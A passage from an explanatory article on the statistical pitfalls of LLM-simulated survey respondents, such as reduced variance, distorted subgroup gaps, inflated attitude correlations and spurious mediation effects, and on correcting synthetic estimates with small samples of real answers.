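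Narrow answers also make an average look more precise than it is (last row of the table), because the standard error is the SD divided by the square root of the number of respondents. This matters more when the average is wrong. Suppose the true mean is 3.2 and the model's answers average 3.4. Adding synthetic respondents then narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 25 respondents, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3.15 to 3.65 and includes the true mean, but with 1,000 it runs from 3.36 to 3.44 and excludes it.

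A simple comparison shows how little a large synthetic sample may be worth. The typical error of a random sample of $n$ people is $1/\sqrt n$ SDs. If a model's average is off by $b$ SDs, then even an unlimited number of synthetic respondents is only as accurate as

$$n=\frac{1}{b^2}$$

real ones. An error of 0.2 points with an SD of 1.1 corresponds to about 30 people. In the European study by Suchecki and Florès, Gemini's average was off by 0.44 human SDs on a typical question, which corresponds to about five. Real surveys have errors of their own, since some kinds of people refuse to take part, but few are as inaccurate as a random sample of five.

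Making the personas more representative does not remove this error, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out.

### Polls and differences between groups

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, tested whether synthetic surveys can duplicate the results of its high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that synthetic surveys using digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same study).

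Other researchers found the opposite in *Necessary for What?* (2026), where models made groups look more alike than they are. They used the recorded attributes of real American panel members and varied whose profile the model received and how many facts the profile contained. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but reduced or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin.

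A model can produce both results by giving every member of a group that group's most common answer. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another agree with a statement, the simulated figures are 100 and 0 percent, and a gap of 10 points becomes 100. If 70 and 55 percent agree, both simulated figures are 100 percent, and the 15-point gap disappears. Agreement then also looks universal, as it did for some of Pew's questions. Real models follow this pattern less rigidly, and it can't explain reversed differences, which also require a model to misrepresent a group's views. But because the pattern widens some gaps and removes others, no single correction factor will repair the gaps between groups.

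*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys on seven topics, from health and crime to values. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differ most. On some questions they erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

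Overall, the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than a benchmark that gave every group the survey's average answer. This undermines the use of personas to study subgroups, though slightly less than it seems to, because the benchmark contains the true average and the models had to estimate it. A model that got every difference between groups right could still be less accurate than the benchmark if its answers were too high or too low overall.

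An overall estimate can also be close when the estimates for particular groups are far off. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a test in which the synthetic figure for approval of President Trump was off by about four points, while estimates of opinion among Hispanic and Black respondents were off by roughly 15 points on average. Errors reached 30 points for small subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. Some of the largest errors are probably noise in the human data, since a percentage based on 50 people can easily be 10 points off by chance.

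### Regression coefficients and belief systems

Errors about groups matter most in regression, which estimates how an answer changes with a person's attributes. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas copied from respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. The model rated 11 social and political groups on "feeling thermometers", which run from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its average ratings were close to the human ones, but its ratings varied less, and the regression coefficients estimated from them often differed significantly from those estimated from the human data.

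A model can get a population's average right and a regression coefficient wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Suppose Democrats rate labour unions at 65 and Republicans rate them at 45, with equal numbers of each. The mean is 55 and the coefficient for party is 20. If a model exaggerates the gap and answers 75 and 35, the mean is still 55, but the coefficient is 40.

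Synthetic answers also vary too little within groups, which makes the standard errors of the coefficients too small. In the example with managers, with 200 respondents per group, the difference of 0.3 is 2.7 standard errors in the human sample and 5 in the synthetic one. Since synthetic respondents cost so little, a researcher can also add enough of them to make any difference significant, including one that exists only in the model.

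Bisbee and colleagues also found that small changes to the prompt altered the answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results three months later. ChatGPT 3.5 is obsolete, so its exact errors matter little, but the loss of variation has persisted in newer models.

Newer models also distort the relationships between attitudes. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude items. They used polychoric correlations to measure how far one opinion predicts another, which political scientists call constraint. These correlations estimate how strongly two attitudes would correlate if respondents could answer on a continuous scale instead of choosing from a few categories.

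They then summarized all the correlations in two ways. One is the share of the total variance that lies along the single most important dimension. If every pair of items correlated at $r$, this share would be

$$\frac{1+51r}{52},$$

or 12 percent for correlations of 0.1 and 31 percent for correlations of 0.3. The second measure uses the determinant of the correlation matrix. For two items, the determinant is $1-r^2$. With any number of items, it is 1 if none of them correlate and falls toward 0 as the items become predictable from one another.

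Across models, constraint was substantially higher among the personas than among real Americans. The leading dimension was too strong, and secondary dimensions, such as one that might separate economic views from religious ones, were missing. Holding demographic traits constant reduced constraint much more in the models than in people. The personas' opinions are therefore correlated largely because they all follow from the same few facts about the persona, as expected if the models were giving stereotyped responses.

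A researcher studying polarization with such a sample would overestimate how often people take the same political side across issues. In the European study, two questions typically correlated at about 0.20 among people and 0.38 in Gemini's answers. If three issues each divide the public in half and attitudes follow a bell curve, about 35 percent of people are on the same side on all three when the correlations are 0.20, and 44 percent are when the correlations are 0.38. The synthetic sample would therefore include too few people with mixed views, whom campaigns often want to understand.

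### Predictions and indirect effects

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested directly what happens when a researcher builds a statistical model from synthetic answers and applies it to real people. They fitted a regression to each synthetic sample of Lithuanian employees and used it to predict the answers of employees it had not encountered. They measured its success by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the mean}}.$$

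A regression fitted to real answers reached an $R^2$ of 0.28, while regressions fitted to synthetic answers averaged −0.14. Their squared error was on average 14 percent higher than if they had predicted the human average for everyone.

The negative $R^2$ shows that the regressions were useless as they stood, but not whether the models had the relations between attitudes wrong. If predictions are too high or too low by $b$ human SDs on average, $R^2$ falls by $b^2$, so an average error of 0.65 SDs would lower the $R^2$ of an otherwise good regression from 0.28 to −0.14. A researcher who knows the real average can easily correct this kind of error, but not wrong relations between attitudes.

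The second test concerned indirect effects. The employee survey was originally about whether attitudes toward change affect performance by way of engagement. A mediation analysis estimates this in two steps. The first, $a$, is the effect of attitudes on engagement. The second, $b$, is the effect of engagement on performance among people with the same attitudes. The indirect effect is the product $ab$. If all variables have an SD of 1, both steps follow from the correlations between attitudes ($X$), engagement ($M$) and performance ($Y$):

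$$a=r_{XM},\qquad b=\frac{r_{MY}-r_{XM}\,r_{XY}}{1-r_{XM}^2}.$$

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined seven such paths that were not significant among the employees. Four of them were significant in the synthetic data. Made-up correlations illustrate how this can happen:

| | Real employees | Synthetic employees |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and engagement | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Engagement and performance | 0.30 | 0.60 |
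| Attitudes and performance | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| First step, $a$ | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second step, $b$ | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Indirect effect, $ab$ | 0.03 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.10 is not significant in a sample of 263 real employees, so the researcher finds no clear indirect effect. Both steps are well past the threshold for significance with synthetic employees, even though there are only 100 of them. This happens because the synthetic answers are too coherent, not because their range is narrow, since narrowing the range evenly leaves correlations unchanged.

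Some of the four effects may be real but exaggerated in the synthetic data, since a survey of a few hundred people can miss a small effect. Either way, a researcher relying on the synthetic data would publish a finding that the real employees' answers do not support. Neither adding an instruction to counteract the bias nor including complete sets of real employees' answers as examples in the prompt closed the gap between synthetic and human data.

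### A respondent without opinions

Narrow answers also affect studies that ask which social groups a model agrees with most. These studies usually don't use personas. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, ten models answered questions about values and politics as themselves, and the researchers compared each model's most frequent answer with the answers of 50,116 Europeans. For a question with $R$ answer options, the alignment between a person's answer $a_p$ and the model's answer $a_m$ is

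$$A=1-\frac{|a_p-a_m|}{R}.$$

A group's alignment score is the average over all questions and all members of the group. The use of the scale can affect this score. Suppose two groups are each split evenly on a five-point item, one between 2 and 4 and the other between 1 and 5. A respondent who always picks the midpoint scores 0.8 with the first group and 0.6 with the second.

The midpoint can even be the highest-scoring answer, because the score rewards a model for being close to everyone's answers, not for matching any of them exactly. In the earlier example about workplace changes, the most common answer among real employees was 4, chosen by 30 percent. A model that answers 4 scores 0.78, while one that answers 3, the midpoint, scores 0.80, and no single answer scores higher.

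The differences between groups in the European study are small enough for this to matter. Alignment was highest for Sweden and lowest for Bulgaria, a difference of 0.09. The largest gap between religious groups was 0.051, between Protestants and Muslims, and women scored about 0.01 higher than men. On five-point items, a respondent who always chose the midpoint would produce the same three gaps if one group's answers were on average 0.45, 0.26 and 0.05 steps further from the centre than the other's. People in different countries and social classes may well differ this much in how strongly they express themselves.

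The two models that tend to answer at the midpoint, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also had the highest alignment scores of the ten, at 0.745 and 0.708. The lowest was 0.581. This is consistent with the measure favouring moderate answers, but two models are weak evidence, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly as high as Mistral Large, at 0.703.

The researchers checked whether the models' use of the scale explained the results, and concluded that it did not explain the main ones, such as higher alignment with richer and better-educated people. That seems reasonable, because the pattern across groups was similar for models that do not favour the midpoint. But they think it could account for part of the pattern for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large. Other researchers can make the same check at no cost by calculating the midpoint respondent's score for every group. If these scores rank the groups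 in the same order as the model's scores do, the ranking is poor evidence about the model's values.

### Why rankings and directions often survive

Synthetic respondents are more useful when the researcher only needs to rank items or find the direction of a relationship. In the product surveys by Maier and colleagues, direct ratings ranked the products fairly well even though they clustered on 3. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė likewise conclude that the models reproduce the direction of relationships between attitudes, but not their strength.

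A ranking survives because many errors do not affect it. If a model's average for product $j$ is

$$\text{synthetic mean}_j=c+k\times\text{human mean}_j,$$

then any positive $k$ leaves the products in the right order, however wrong the level $c$ is and however much a small $k$ compresses the differences. The same respondents judge every product, so a general pessimism or a dislike of the number 5 affects all products alike and drops out of the comparison.

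A comparison between social groups lacks this protection. The model may overestimate managers' ratings and underestimate everybody else's, and these errors add up instead of cancelling. This may be why models can rank products usefully and still, as Ratto found, rarely reproduce which groups differ most. A ranking of products can fail for the same reason if the model underrates one product in particular, for example because it is a new kind of product.

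Elections are another favourable case, since party predicts most people's votes. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. Measured by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, the synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the polling averages by 6.4. The gap is modest for a method that requires no interviews, but 14 races are too few to measure it precisely.

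A researcher choosing which of five slogans to test on real people can therefore reasonably start with synthetic respondents. If the ranking is wrong, the researcher will probably find out in the real test, unless the best slogan was left off the shortlist. To estimate how many people like the winning slogan, the researcher needs answers from real people.

### Correcting an estimate with real answers

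A few real answers can remove the bias from a synthetic average. The researcher asks a small random sample of $n$ people the question and has the model answer for the same people. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how wrong the model is. The researcher then subtracts this error from the average of $N$ further synthetic respondents. The rectified mean is

$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\hat y_i}_{\text{synthetic mean}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\lambda\hat y_j)}_{\text{correction}},$$

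where $y$ is a real answer, $\hat y$ is a synthetic one and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model.

Suppose the answers of 100 real people average 3.45. The model's answers average 3.05 for the same 100 people and 3.10 for 5,000 others. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 3.10 + (3.45 − 3.05) = 3.50. The model's answers are 0.4 points too low, but that error cancels. Their only effect is to raise the estimate by 0.05 points, because the 100 people probably answer that much lower than the population, given who happens to be among them. With $\lambda=0.3$, the estimate is 3.465, and with $\lambda=0$ it is 3.45, the average of the real answers.

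This method cannot do much harm if the researcher chooses $\lambda$ well, but how much does it help? The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-\lambda\hat y)}{n}.$$

The first term vanishes when there are very many synthetic respondents. With the best $\lambda$, the second becomes $(1-r^2)\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$, where $r$ is the correlation between real and synthetic answers for the same people. The real sample is then worth as much as one that is larger by a fraction

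$$\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}.$$

For Gemini in the European study, $r$ was 0.28, which would make a sample of 100 real people about as precise as one of 109. For the best of Kinzinger and Hartmann's German twins, $r$ was 0.59, which would make it about as precise as one of 153, though mostly on questions about circumstances such as housing and work.

Narrow answers do not weaken this kind of correction. If personas explain 19 percent of the variance in people's answers, a model that always gives the conditional mean reaches a correlation of 0.44 with those answers, for a gain of 23 percent. A model that draws realistic random answers from each persona's distribution reaches only 0.19, for a gain of 4 percent, because the randomness is unrelated to the real person's answer. Techniques that widen the answers therefore make a synthetic sample look more like the public but can make it less useful for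 this correction.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried the method on a US diet survey and on two Pew questions, about living standards and the Supreme Court. They used four small models, including GPT-4o mini, and 100 real answers for each correction. Errors are percentages of the true mean, averaged over the three questions:

| How the model produced the answers | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
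|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Persona written from the person's earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Training on earlier waves of the survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

A fourth method, training on other survey questions, had the largest error before correction, at 86 percent. None of the four beat a crude baseline, which was off by 24 percent. The baseline used random answers for the Pew questions and the previous day's answers for the diet survey.

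The large drop in error comes from the real people's answers, whose plain average would also have been unbiased. The last column shows that the model added little. On average, it made the answers of 100 people as informative as those of 102 to 107 people, and in the best single case, 114. The procedure gave the models little weight, with an average $\lambda$ of 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. When Krsteski and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1, the estimates became less precise than those from the real answers alone. In Kim and Cho's Korean panel, too, the real answers used for the correction were more accurate by themselves.

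Researchers can also train the model on real answers, but they cannot use the same answers for correction, because a model will look too accurate on people it has learned from. Krsteski and colleagues divided a budget of 1,000 real answers to the diet survey in different ways. The error was smallest when they used 20 percent for training and 80 percent for correction. Using more for training increased the gain in effective sample size but made the estimate more biased and less certain. They recommend reserving most of the answers for correction, rather than following the common practice of using them all for training.

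For a single question, it may be better not to train the model. The gains in this experiment were only about 1 percent, apparently measured against the answers left for correction. The loss from setting aside 200 of 1,000 answers for training is much larger, since the average of 1,000 answers has a variance 20 percent lower than the average of 800. Training makes more sense if the researcher will reuse the model for questions that nobody has asked yet, although the correction is not available for those questions.

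The correction also applies only to the statistic it was calculated for. The individual answers do not change, so correlations and subgroup results can still be wrong after the mean is corrected. In the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues shifted everybody's answers by the same overall correction. The error for men fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent, but the error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. Correcting each group separately would avoid this, but it requires enough real answers from every group, and those are hardest to get from the small groups that researchers most want to simulate.
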